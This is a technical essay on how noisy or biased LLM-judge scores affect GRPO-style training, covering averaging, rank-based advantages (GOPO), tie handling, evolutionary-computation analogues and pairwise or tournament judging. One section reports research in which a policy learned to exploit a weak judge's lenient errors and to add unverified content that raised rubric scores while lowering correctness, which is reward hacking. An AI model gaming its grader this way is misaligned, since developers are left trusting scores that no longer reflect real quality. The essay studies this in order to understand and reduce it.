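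Another of Lin's experiments complicates the case for narrow criteria. On twelve questions, Lin removed the criteria and score levels but kept the official answer, and reliability barely changed (0.880 to 0.888). Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074. For exam questions, then, reliability depended mostly on the official answer. Criteria may matter more for requests that have no single right answer, but this experiment doesn't test that.

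### What averaging repeated scores can fix

A developer can reduce judge noise by scoring each answer several times and taking the average. If the errors are independent, averaging *k* scores divides the noise variance by *k*. The *Spearman–Brown formula*, which testing specialists use to predict the effect of lengthening a test, gives the new reliability:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the reliability of one score. On prompt B, averaging 16 scores reduces the noise from 0.05 to 0.0125 and raises reliability from 0.14 to 0.72.

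| Scores averaged | Reliability on prompt A | Reliability on prompt B | Chance of ordering two answers correctly on prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 71% |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 82% |
| 56 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 90% |

On prompt A, where the answers differ more, repeated scoring is hardly worth the extra judge calls. This fits Lin's finding that averaging three gradings left the main results unchanged, since the answers to most of those questions differed widely in quality. On prompt B, repeated scoring helps a lot, but scoring each of eight answers 16 times takes 128 judge calls per group instead of eight. A developer could avoid many of these calls by repeating the scoring only for groups that are nearly tied.

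A less noisy judge can have the same effect as repeated scoring. If a ten-item checklist has a noise of 0.013, as the error rate estimated from *SWE Atlas* implies, a single score has a reliability of about 0.7 on prompt B.

Setting the temperature to 0 also makes scores more repeatable, because the judge then gives its most probable verdict nearly every time. If that verdict is wrong, averaging repeated scores does little to correct it. In Sunkavalli's audit, between 38 and 100 percent of the variance between repeated scores came from the temperature setting. Changing it to 0 moved each judge's average score by less than 1 percent of the scale, so the judges remained about as harsh or lenient as before.

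### What averaging leaves in place

Sunkavalli treated language models the way exam boards treat human examiners, and fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting data. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each judge scored each of its essays at least three times.

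Each of the twelve judges scored consistently. Nine reached a reliability of 0.80 with one score per Portuguese essay, and the other three needed two scores. But the judges differed greatly in severity. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Their correlations with the human scores were still similar, from 0.47 to 0.56 across all twelve, because adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation.

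Two trained people had marked each English essay, so Sunkavalli could compare the judges' errors with the differences between human markers. Even when three of its scores were averaged, the best judge had a smaller error than the difference between human markers on only one of four essay sets. Sunkavalli concludes that repeated scoring makes a biased score more precise but not more accurate.

A judge that is equally harsh on every answer does little harm in GRPO. If it takes 189 points off every answer in a group, subtracting the group's mean cancels the deduction. Replacing the judge with a new version also does little harm, as long as one version scores the whole group. Going from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the essay scores by 133 points on average, which would disrupt grading against a fixed pass mark but not comparisons within a group.

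Only errors that differ from answer to answer matter for GRPO. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in the Portuguese scores suggests how large these errors are. The table converts the three relevant parts into standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of differences between essays on one topic | Standard deviation | Effect of averaging 16 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Differences on which the judges agree | 0.117 | None |
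| One judge's repeated disagreement with the others about particular essays | 0.059 | None |
| Random variation between repeats | 0.043 | Falls to 0.011 |

The repeated disagreement has almost twice the variance of the random noise. It may understate the judges' bias, because a preference shared by all twelve would count as an agreed difference between answers.

If this repeated error stayed at 0.059 while the quality spread narrowed to 0.02, averages of 16 scores would have a test–retest reliability of about 0.97, but quality would account for only 10 percent of their variance. A developer who checked only whether the scores repeat would think the judge was excellent. The problem may be less severe in practice, because answers from one policy are probably more alike than essays by different students, and the judge's errors on them may be more alike too.

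### What training does with noise and bias

Write an answer's score as *r* = *q*(*y*) + *b*(*y*) + *e*, where *q*(*y*) is its true quality, *b*(*y*) is the judge's repeated error on it, and *e* is random noise that averages zero for every answer. With centered scores, the average update is then proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[q(y)+b(y)\big]$$

Random noise in the judge's scores averages out over many training steps, although it makes individual steps erratic. Because the judge's bias does not average out, the policy learns to increase the sum of quality and bias.

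Over many scores, a judge's bias adds up faster than its noise. Suppose a judge gives one style of answer an undeserved 0.01 and its noise is 0.05. In one score, the noise is typically five times as large as the bias. Over *n* scores, the total bias grows in proportion to *n*, while the total noise typically grows only in proportion to √*n*. The two totals are equal after 25 scores, and after 2,500 the total bias is ten times as large as the total noise.

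Near a rubric's maximum, random mistakes can turn into bias. A perfect answer can't score above full marks, so a mistake can only lower its score. If the judge wrongly fails 1 percent of the checks on plainly worded answers and 5 percent on unusually worded ones, the two kinds average 0.99 and 0.95 even when both are perfect. Although each deduction is random, the 0.04 difference is systematic and twice the quality spread on prompt B, and training would gradually remove the unusual wording.

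*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learned a judge's errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results. Even before training, the weak judge erred mostly toward leniency. On the untrained model's science answers, it wrongly passed 19.8 percent of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4 percent, according to a majority of the three checkers.

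At regular intervals, the team measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to pass were rejected by all three checkers. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 percent on science prompts. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Chance alone would produce some wrong passes, so the rise in the share is better evidence of learned bias than its level. On the separate HealthBench benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

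In 36 percent of the cases where the judge wrongly passed a criterion, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in the remaining 29 percent it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the required claim. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake, but only about a seventh as many.

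Even an accurate judge can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2 percent of the weight in their rubrics went to criteria that reward the presence of content, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6 percent went to criteria that penalize faults, such as false claims. During training, the share of content criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of fault criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

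The three frontier models then compared the untrained model with the policy trained on medical prompts using the stronger judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they could not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

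This pattern suggests that the policy learned to add content whether or not it was correct. The evidence is correlational because the team did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric. The team also ran each configuration only once. The policy was still far from its performance ceiling. Real improvements would be scarcer near the ceiling, so a judge's bias could account for more of the differences left to learn.

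### Bias among the best answers

None of these studies isolates the errors a judge repeats when answers to the same prompt all deserve nearly full marks. The closest evidence is an exploratory part of Sunkavalli's audit, which measures the judges' severity at different levels of quality. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of this gap is an artifact, because some of the essays with the highest human scores were marked generously by chance, and a second marker would also tend to score them lower.

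The English essays allowed a fairer test, because Sunkavalli could group them by one person's marks and compare the judges' marks with another person's. On two of the four sets, all eleven judges were relatively harsher on stronger essays. One set did not show this pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite. A judge that compresses the top of the scale in this way gives excellent answers more similar marks, but it may still rank them correctly.

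Yagubyan's pairs of answers are near the top of the scale. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer labeled A on 72 percent of the questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for whichever answer comes first. But GPT-4o-mini had generated the A answers, so it may have favored its own answers. The other judge chose A on 59 percent of the questions, which is within the range of chance.

Lin looked for a preference for longer answers and found none. Sonnet 5's exam answers were more than twice as long as Luna's but averaged 0.875 of full marks, close to Luna's 0.868. But Lin notes that the exams included few comparisons between two good answers. A direct measurement would need people to rank near-perfect answers to the same prompt, and a judge to score each answer enough times to average out the noise.

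## Replacing scores with ranks

A developer who doubts that the exact size of a judge's scores means much can keep only their order. The *rank transform* sorts the scores in a group and replaces them with evenly spaced values. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, used it to train language models. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), is GRPO with a different formula for the advantage:

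$$A_i=2-\big(\rho(i)-1\big)\frac{4}{G-1}$$

Here ρ(*i*) is the rank of answer *i*, counting from 1 for the best. The best answer always gets +2 and the worst −2, a range the team chose to match two standard deviations on either side of the mean. In a group of eight, neighboring answers are 4/7 apart, so the advantages are +2.00, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2.00. These eight values are the same for every prompt throughout training.

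### Why order might be more trustworthy than distance

The argument for GOPO starts from how developers train reward models. People compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Choi and colleagues argue that a model trained this way is good at identifying the better answer, but that the sizes of its score differences are noisy and poorly calibrated. Unlike GRPO, GOPO ignores those sizes.

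The formula does give meaning to the distance between two scores. A gap of 0.1 means the higher-scored answer has a 52 percent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 means it has a 95 percent chance. The comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the probabilities. GRPO already removes that level by subtracting the mean. The case for discarding distances therefore depends on whether reward models get them wrong in practice, particularly on answers unlike those in their training data.

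The argument is weaker for rubric rewards, because the distances between rubric scores come from weights that someone chose. If the bicarbonate answers that scored 0.94 and 0.38 were neighbors in a ranking, GOPO would treat the gap between them like the gap between any other two neighbors.

### The experiments and the size of the updates

The team used both methods to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. The main tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying in a chat, and open reward models scored the answers. GPT-5 compared the two policies at the same training step. It chose a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the policy that won the most criteria won the prompt.

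The table summarizes GOPO's win rates across all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures. The last column is the average win rate across the three temperatures at the end of training.

| Model | Task | Range | Average | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Summaries | 0.51–0.62 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1.7B | Chat | 0.47–0.57 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 4B | Summaries | 0.46–0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4B | Chat | 0.47–0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
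| 8B | Summaries | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 8B | Chat | 0.46–0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GOPO usually beat GRPO, but by a small margin, and GRPO did better in 22 of the 168 comparisons. These results don't support the paper's claim that GOPO is guaranteed to do at least as well as GRPO whenever training stops. The confidence intervals come from sampling answers several times from the same trained policies, so they don't include variation between training runs.

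The gain in speed looks larger. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, for example at step 100 of 200 when training the 8B model to summarize. At that point, the GOPO model's answers were about as good as those of the fully trained GRPO policy, with a win rate of 0.52. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the 1.7B model also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints with GOPO.

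Some of this speed may come from larger updates. The squared advantages in a GRPO group average 1, whereas in a GOPO group they average

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

With eight answers, this ratio is 1.71, so a typical GOPO advantage is about 31 percent larger. The ratio falls to 1.51 with sixteen answers and approaches 4/3 as groups grow. Choi and colleagues derived this formula and proved that the expected squared size of the random part of the update is proportional to the mean squared advantage if the answers' gradients vary independently and by the same amount. They also observed that GOPO's policy moved away from its starting point faster than GRPO's, as one would expect from larger steps.

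The comparisons matched the number of steps but not how far the policies had moved. A fairer test would divide GOPO's advantages by 1.31, or compare the policies once they had drifted equally far. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients, so it would cancel much of a constant increase in the advantages. But even with Adam, larger advantages carry more weight relative to the penalty for drifting. The experiments show that GOPO as a whole often learned faster than GRPO at the same settings, but not how much of that gain came from ignoring the gaps between scores.

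They also don't test what happens near a ceiling. The reward models had no maximum score, and their finely graded outputs would seldom tie.

### One extreme score

Ranks have a clear advantage when one score is far from the rest. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, analyzed what such an outlier does to GRPO. Suppose one of *G* scores moves further and further away. Its own advantage can't exceed √(*G*−1) in size, but the standard deviation keeps growing, and the advantages of any two other answers differ by

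$$A_i-A_k=\frac{r_i-r_k}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In a group of eight with one very low score, the other seven advantages all approach +0.38, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of those seven answers is best.

Rubric scores have a lower bound, but one low score can still greatly change the other answers' advantages under GRPO. If seven answers score 1.00, 0.98, 0.96 and so on down to 0.88, and the eighth scores 0.86, the advantages of the best and seventh answers differ by 2.62. If the eighth scores 0 instead, perhaps because the judge failed to read it, the difference falls to 0.38 and even the seventh answer gets a positive advantage. The eighth answer ranks last in both cases, so the advantages under GOPO stay the same.

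Li and colleagues show that replacing the group's mean with a more robust center, such as the median, doesn't solve the problem. If the outlier still enters the measure of spread, it flattens the other answers, and if it doesn't, its own advantage can become enormous. They instead limit each score's distance *u* from the center with the function

$$\chi_\kappa(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}$$

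This limit barely changes distances much smaller than κ and keeps even very large ones from exceeding κ. The training code then divides the limited distances by their typical size. The table applies this method to the example with κ set to 0.1, using the median as the center instead of the team's more elaborate estimate.

| Method | Score of the eighth answer | Best answer | Seventh answer | Eighth answer |
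|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.86 | +1.53 | −1.09 | −1.53 |
| GRPO | 0.00 | +0.57 | +0.18 | −2.63 |
| GOPO | 0.86 or 0.00 | +2.00 | −1.43 | −2.00 |
| Limited distances | 0.00 | +1.18 | −0.92 | −2.04 |

Limiting the distances keeps the other seven answers clearly separated, and two answers with almost the same score still get almost the same advantage. The drawback is that the developer has to choose κ.

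Neither method can distinguish a correct extreme score from a mistaken one. If a judge mistakenly gives a poor answer the highest score in the group, GOPO gives that answer +2. The mistake lowers each of the other answers by at most one place, or 0.57 in a group of eight.

Ranks also remove the effect of uneven stretching of the scale, as long as the judge keeps the answers in the right order. Standardization only removes the effect of adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive number. It doesn't correct for a judge who squeezes excellent answers into the top few hundredths of the scale while spreading out the mediocre ones, as Sunkavalli's judges may have done on two of the four sets of English essays.

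### A spread that never shrinks

GOPO loses all information about how much better one answer is than another. In a group of eight, the advantages of answers with adjacent ranks differ by 0.57, whether their scores differ by 0.001 or by 0.5. GRPO keeps the relative spacing of the scores. For scores of 1.000, 0.999 and 0.500, GRPO gives advantages of +0.71, +0.70 and −1.41. GOPO gives +2, 0 and −2, so the second answer isn't reinforced even though it is practically as good as the first.

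Choi and colleagues present this as a strength because it amplifies small but reliable differences instead of discarding prompts with little variance. That benefit depends on the differences being reliable. Ranks are computed from the same scores that GRPO uses, and on prompt B the judge orders a pair correctly only 62 percent of the time, so the ranking is mostly noise but still produces a full-sized update.

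Ranking also changes the goal of training. If *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the other answers that answer *i* outscores, the GOPO formula is the same as

$$A_i=4\Big(w_i-\tfrac12\Big)$$

The judge scores each answer separately, but GOPO trains the policy on how the answers rank, ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose the policy can choose between a cautious answer that always scores 0.95 and an ambitious one that scores 1.0 60 percent of the time and 0.2 otherwise, and it can't tell in advance which score an ambitious answer will get. The ambitious answer usually ranks higher, so GOPO makes it more probable. If the policy switched to it completely, the average score would fall from 0.95 to 0.68. Training on centered scores would favor the cautious answer because its average score is higher.

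### Ties

GOPO assigns each answer its own rank from 1 to *G*, but its definition has no rule for equal scores, which are common near a rubric's maximum.

Sorting routines put even tied answers in some order, often the order in which the policy wrote them. With seven scores of 1.0 and one of 0.9, the low answer gets an advantage of −2.00. The seven perfect answers get the other values, from +2.00 to −1.43, in an order unrelated to quality. Three of them get negative advantages and become less probable. Only a third of the group's squared advantage reflects the difference between the low answer and the rest, and the other two thirds come from the arbitrary order of the tied answers.

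Arbitrary tie-breaking is worse for groups with eight equal scores. GRPO gives these groups no weight, but tie-breaking would turn each into a full-sized random update. The errors would cancel on average but make training much more erratic.

Giving tied answers the same rank removes the element of chance, but their advantages depend on which rank they share. One option is to give all seven perfect answers first place, as sports competitions do. Another is to rank each answer by how many answers score lower, as *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does. All seven would then get the value for seventh place, because only one answer scores lower. A third is to average the places that the tied answers occupy. The table shows the advantages that each option produces on GOPO's scale from −2 to +2.

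| Treatment of ties | Each perfect answer | Answer at 0.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary order | +2.00 to −1.43 | −2.00 | 0 |
| All take the highest place | +2.00 | −2.00 | +12 |
| Count of lower-scoring answers | −1.43 | −2.00 | −12 |
| Average place | +0.29 | −2.00 | 0 |

Only giving tied answers the average of their places treats equal answers equally and keeps the advantages centered. Ranking each answer by the number of lower-scoring answers would make all eight answers less probable, even the perfect ones. The 2022 paper avoids this by rescaling the ranks to the range that occurs. Averaging the places is the same as counting a tie as half a win. Li and colleagues use a similar half weight in their robust center, because a one-sided rule can shift the center even when all the scores are equal.

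Average places also make some spreads shrink again. If *m* of the *G* answers share the higher of two scores, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{high}}=\frac{2(G-m)}{G-1},\qquad A_{\text{low}}=-\frac{2m}{G-1}$$

These are the values that centering would give to scores of 1 and 0, multiplied by 2*G*/(*G*−1). A group of eight that splits seven to one therefore has 44 percent of the squared weight of an evenly split group, whereas GRPO gives both the same weight. However, the low answer gets −2.00 whether it fails one criterion or all ten.

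### Ranks in evolutionary computation

Programmers have used ranks in *genetic algorithms*, which imitate natural selection, since the 1980s. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, gives the better ones more offspring, and varies the offspring to produce new candidates. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) distinguishes a candidate's evaluation, which doesn't depend on the other candidates, from its fitness, which always does. An answer's score and its advantage differ in a similar way.

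In the original scheme, a candidate's expected number of offspring is its score divided by the population's average score. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* list several problems with this scheme, including two that depend on how far apart the scores are. One excellent candidate can quickly take over a weak population, and selection almost stops once the scores are similar. For example, if the average is 0.97, a candidate that scores 0.98 has only 1.01 expected offspring.

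James Baker proposed ranking in a 1985 paper in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, mainly to solve the takeover problem. His scheme gives the best candidate a fixed expected number of offspring, MAX, and the worst about 2 − MAX, with the others spaced evenly between them. With MAX at 2, he found the pressure too strong, because it drove a population of 50 toward uniformity in every generation, even when all the scores were within 10 percent of the average. He used 1.1 instead, which gave the best candidate about 1.1 expected offspring and the worst about 0.9.

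Baker tested this gentler version on Shekel's foxholes, a standard problem with many local optima. After 2,000 trials, score-based selection had lost nearly half of its *alleles*, the alternative gene values a population needs to keep searching. Ranking had lost none and found better solutions, although it was the slowest method at first. GOPO's fixed range from −2 to +2 has the drawback Baker saw in the stronger setting, since it updates the model just as strongly when the answers hardly differ. A smaller range would help in those groups but also weaken the updates from groups whose answers differ widely.

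Later researchers valued ranking for keeping up the pressure. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated how long the best candidate takes to fill all but one place in a population without any new variation. For *n* candidates with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, their approximations are

$$t_{\text{score}}\approx n\ln n-1,\qquad t_{\text{rank}}\approx\log_2 n+\log_2(\ln n)$$

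where the formula for ranking assumes Baker's stronger setting. With 256 candidates, takeover needs about 1,400 generations with score-based selection and only about 10 with ranking. Score-based selection slows down because the surviving candidates become nearly as good as the best one. Ranking keeps doubling the share of the best candidate as long as it is rare.

Fast takeover is useful only if the solution that takes over is good. Goldberg and Deb also examined Genitor, a rank-based system that Whitley introduced in 1989. Whitley wanted direct control over selection, as quoted in PyPop7's software manual, *GENetic ImplemenTOR (GENITOR)*. Goldberg and Deb concluded that the most plausible reason for Genitor's fast convergence was its unusually strong selection pressure, which also risked settling on a poor solution too early. Something similar could explain part of GOPO's speed.

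*Evolution strategies* are closer still to GRPO. They draw candidates from a probability distribution and adjust its parameters to make good candidates more probable. Replacing the raw scores with rank-based values is known as *fitness shaping*. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) uses the update

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}u_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(z_k\mid\theta),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}|u_k|=1$$

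where λ is the number of candidates, *z<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th best of them and *u<sub>k</sub>* is the value for that rank. The second equation fixes the total size of the values, so that changing the shape of the ranking doesn't also change the learning rate. GOPO's comparison with GRPO lacked this safeguard. Its eight advantages add up to 9.1 in absolute size, while GRPO's add up to 7.0 for evenly spaced scores and 5.3 for seven equal scores and one lower.

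Fitness shaping is usually used to protect against outliers. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that extreme scores can distort the gradient and make the search unstable or end it too early. It assigns zero to the worse half of the candidates and values that rise evenly through the better half. The exact values seem to matter little, since *Natural Evolution Strategies* reports that any rank-based values worked about as well if better candidates got higher ones. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) treats ranking and standardization as alternative ways to control the size of the updates.

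### Forced distributions at work

Some employers use a similar system called a *forced distribution*, in which managers must place a fixed share of staff in each rating category, however well everyone has worked. In a version known as "rank and yank", the company dismisses the lowest group every year.

Steve Scullen of Drake University and his colleagues simulated this policy in 2005. Newswise reports that dismissing a fixed percentage of low performers each year improved the simulated workforce, but the benefit shrank over time. If ability is normally distributed and ratings are perfect, replacing the lowest tenth with people of average ability raises the workforce's average by about 0.18 standard deviations. After several rounds, the gains are probably smaller because the lowest tenth are closer to everyone else and new recruits are less likely to be better than the people they replace.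 Rating errors also decide more of the dismissals, while the quota stays the same.

GOPO likewise gives the lowest-ranked answer −2 however good the group has become. Unlike a dismissed employee, though, a wrongly penalized answer can appear again in a later group. *A new hope for rank and yank*, a later simulation, tested probation before dismissal and found that it might keep some of the gains while seeming fairer to staff. A developer could similarly have the judge rescore the lowest-ranked answers before penalizing them.

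## Comparing answers directly instead of scoring each one alone

Standardizing and ranking both use scores that the judge has already given, so neither can separate two tied answers. *Comparative judging* collects new evidence by having the judge read two or more answers together and pick the best. This may reveal differences that the separate scores didn't show. In the bicarbonate example, two answers can pass the same criterion even though one explains the danger of a full dose better, and a direct comparison can detect that difference.

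### An audit of 5,000 prompts

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests how well a judge picks the best of four answers to the same prompt. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Llama-3.3-70B wrote three of the answers, two with the same instructions and one with different instructions, and the larger Llama-405B wrote the fourth. The judge, GPT-5, scored each answer alone from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with the released dataset's reference scores, which are themselves only a proxy for quality.

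The judge's scores and the reference scores had a correlation of 0.47 across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. Much of the overall agreement was therefore about which prompts got good answers, and GRPO discards that information when it subtracts the group mean.

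The judge also used only about 20 different values, so it gave the same score to both answers in 67 percent of pairs. The reference scores tied in 16 percent. To measure the cost, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain over random choice the judge achieved:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\bar q_{\text{judge}}-\bar q_{\text{random}}}{\bar q_{\text{best}}-\bar q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here *q̄* is the average reference score of the answers each method chooses. Recovery was 21.0 percent. The judge found the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice.

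When Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges to fit the reference scores without changing their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23 percent on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, with the option of calling a tie.

| Method | Pairs tied | Correct verdicts, counting a tie as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
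| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

These figures make both methods look slightly better than they are, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. A narrower test used only the 3,662 pairs that were tied on the separate scores but not on the reference scores. Direct comparison was right on 78.5 percent of them, compared with the 50 percent expected from breaking ties at random. Rescaling the original scores could not have produced this gain.

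Accuracy rose from 66 percent for the pairs of answers that differed least to 94 percent for those that differed most. Two excellent answers probably differ little, so 66 percent is the better guide to accuracy when answers are near the ceiling.

The audit measured selection, not training. Five of the six pairs for each prompt compared answers from different models or instructions, whereas all the answers in a GRPO group come from one policy. In a small pilot closer to that case, GPT-4.1-mini scored four answers from Llama-3.3-70B to each of 24 prompts, with GPT-5.2 as the reference. The correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.29 within a prompt, and recovery was 2.2 percent. The pilot did not test direct comparison.

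Landesberg's results for choosing among four answers are also inconsistent. Combining the available comparisons on 3,741 prompts raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 percent, but almost none of these prompts had comparisons for all six pairs. When Landesberg ran all six, recovery was lower than with separate scoring, falling from 26.2 to 12.3 percent with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's separate scores did far better on the 40 prompts than on the original 5,000, so the reversal may not be general.

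A better judge may remove much of the problem even when it scores each answer alone. On a sample of about 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's scores had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4 percent of the possible gain. Llama-3.3-70B recovered 18.6 percent.

### Win rates over all pairs

The simplest way to train on comparisons is to reward each answer with its win rate against the others in its group, as Pref-GRPO (2025) does to train image generators. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons, and a group of 64 needs 2,016. Writing-Zero (2025), a method for creative writing, avoids this growth by picking one answer from the group at random and comparing the others with it. That takes seven comparisons for eight answers, but every reward depends on which answer was picked.

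Comparing answers in pairs is worth the extra reading only if seeing them together makes the judge more accurate. A verdict shows which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose that, on prompt B, the judge compared two answers by giving each a fresh score with the usual noise of 0.05 and reporting only which was higher. If the errors were independent, win rates over all 28 pairs would have a reliability of about 0.3. The judge would read each answer seven times, and averaging seven separate scores per answer would give a reliability of 0.53. To make up for this loss, reading answers together has to reveal differences that the judge misses when reading them separately.

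### Tournament-GRPO

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, replaced the full set of pairs with repeated tournaments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write research reports, with eight reports per prompt. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the prompt, a rubric of five to seven criteria and the competing reports. In the knockout version, a tournament works like this:

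1. The training code shuffles the eight reports and sorts them into four pairs.
2. The judge picks one winner from each pair, and each winner gets a point.
3. The four winners meet in two new pairs, and the two winners get another point.
4. The judge picks the winner of the final, which gets a third point.

This takes seven judge calls and gives the reports 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. The draw matters a great deal. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the second-best report has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and leaving with no points. The team therefore repeats the tournament *M* times with new draws and adds up each report's points, *s<sub>i</sub>*. The reward stretches the totals to run from 0 to 1:

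$$r_i=\frac{s_i-\min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j-\min_j s_j}$$

The code adds one point for following the required format, then computes GRPO advantages.

In the team's other version, the judge picks two winners from each group of four. The four winners then form a single group, from which the judge again picks two, so a tournament takes three calls. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, where the untrained model scored 32.1. The baseline GDPO normalizes each criterion's scores separately before combining them.

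| Reward | Judge calls per group | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one rating per report | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, one score per criterion | 8 per criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GDPO | 8 per criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout, *M* = 1 | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Knockout, *M* = 2 | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Knockout, *M* = 3 | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
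| Knockout, *M* = 4 | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Knockout, *M* = 8 | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 1 | 3 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 2 | 6 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 3 | 9 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 4 | 12 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 8 | 24 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

Yang and colleagues' best setting beat the strongest baseline, GDPO, by 4.38 points. They report a gain of 4.52, but that figure treats the all-pairs method, which scored slightly lower than GDPO, as the strongest baseline. More importantly, they selected the best of ten tournament settings using the same benchmark scores, and each setting had only one training run. The ten settings average 47.1 at step 600 and 51.8 at step 1,100, about one point above all pairs each time. The scores also rise and fall irregularly as the number of tournaments, *M*, increases, which looks more like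 variation between runs than an effect of *M*.

The evidence that comparison beats separate scoring is stronger early in training. At step 600, the all-pairs method led the best separate-scoring method by 3.5 points. By step 1,100, GDPO had caught up, which suggests part of the early gap came from how the other baselines combined their scores.

A judge from another model generation, Qwen3-30B, also scored several of the step-600 policies. The four tournament policies it scored got 38.6 to 43.1, against 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for the best separate-scoring policy. The gains therefore don't come only from fitting the training judge's scoring. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the differences were small. Separate scoring reached 48.2 to 50.6, all pairs 51.7 and the knockouts 51.1 to 52.5.

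Counting calls understates the effect on training time, because each comparison includes two long reports and each round can't start until the previous one finishes. A single knockout uses one call fewer than rating each report once, but training with it took 59.7 hours, compared with an average of 11.5 for the separate-scoring methods. Training with the all-pairs method took 88.6 hours.

### Ranking a whole group in one reading

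A judge can also read all the answers in one call and rank them. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) did this in *Prioritizing the Best* for image questions with checkable final answers. They were concerned that a model can reach the right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. In one example, the reasoning leads to −11 but the final answer is 10, and a program that checks only the final answer gives the response full reward.

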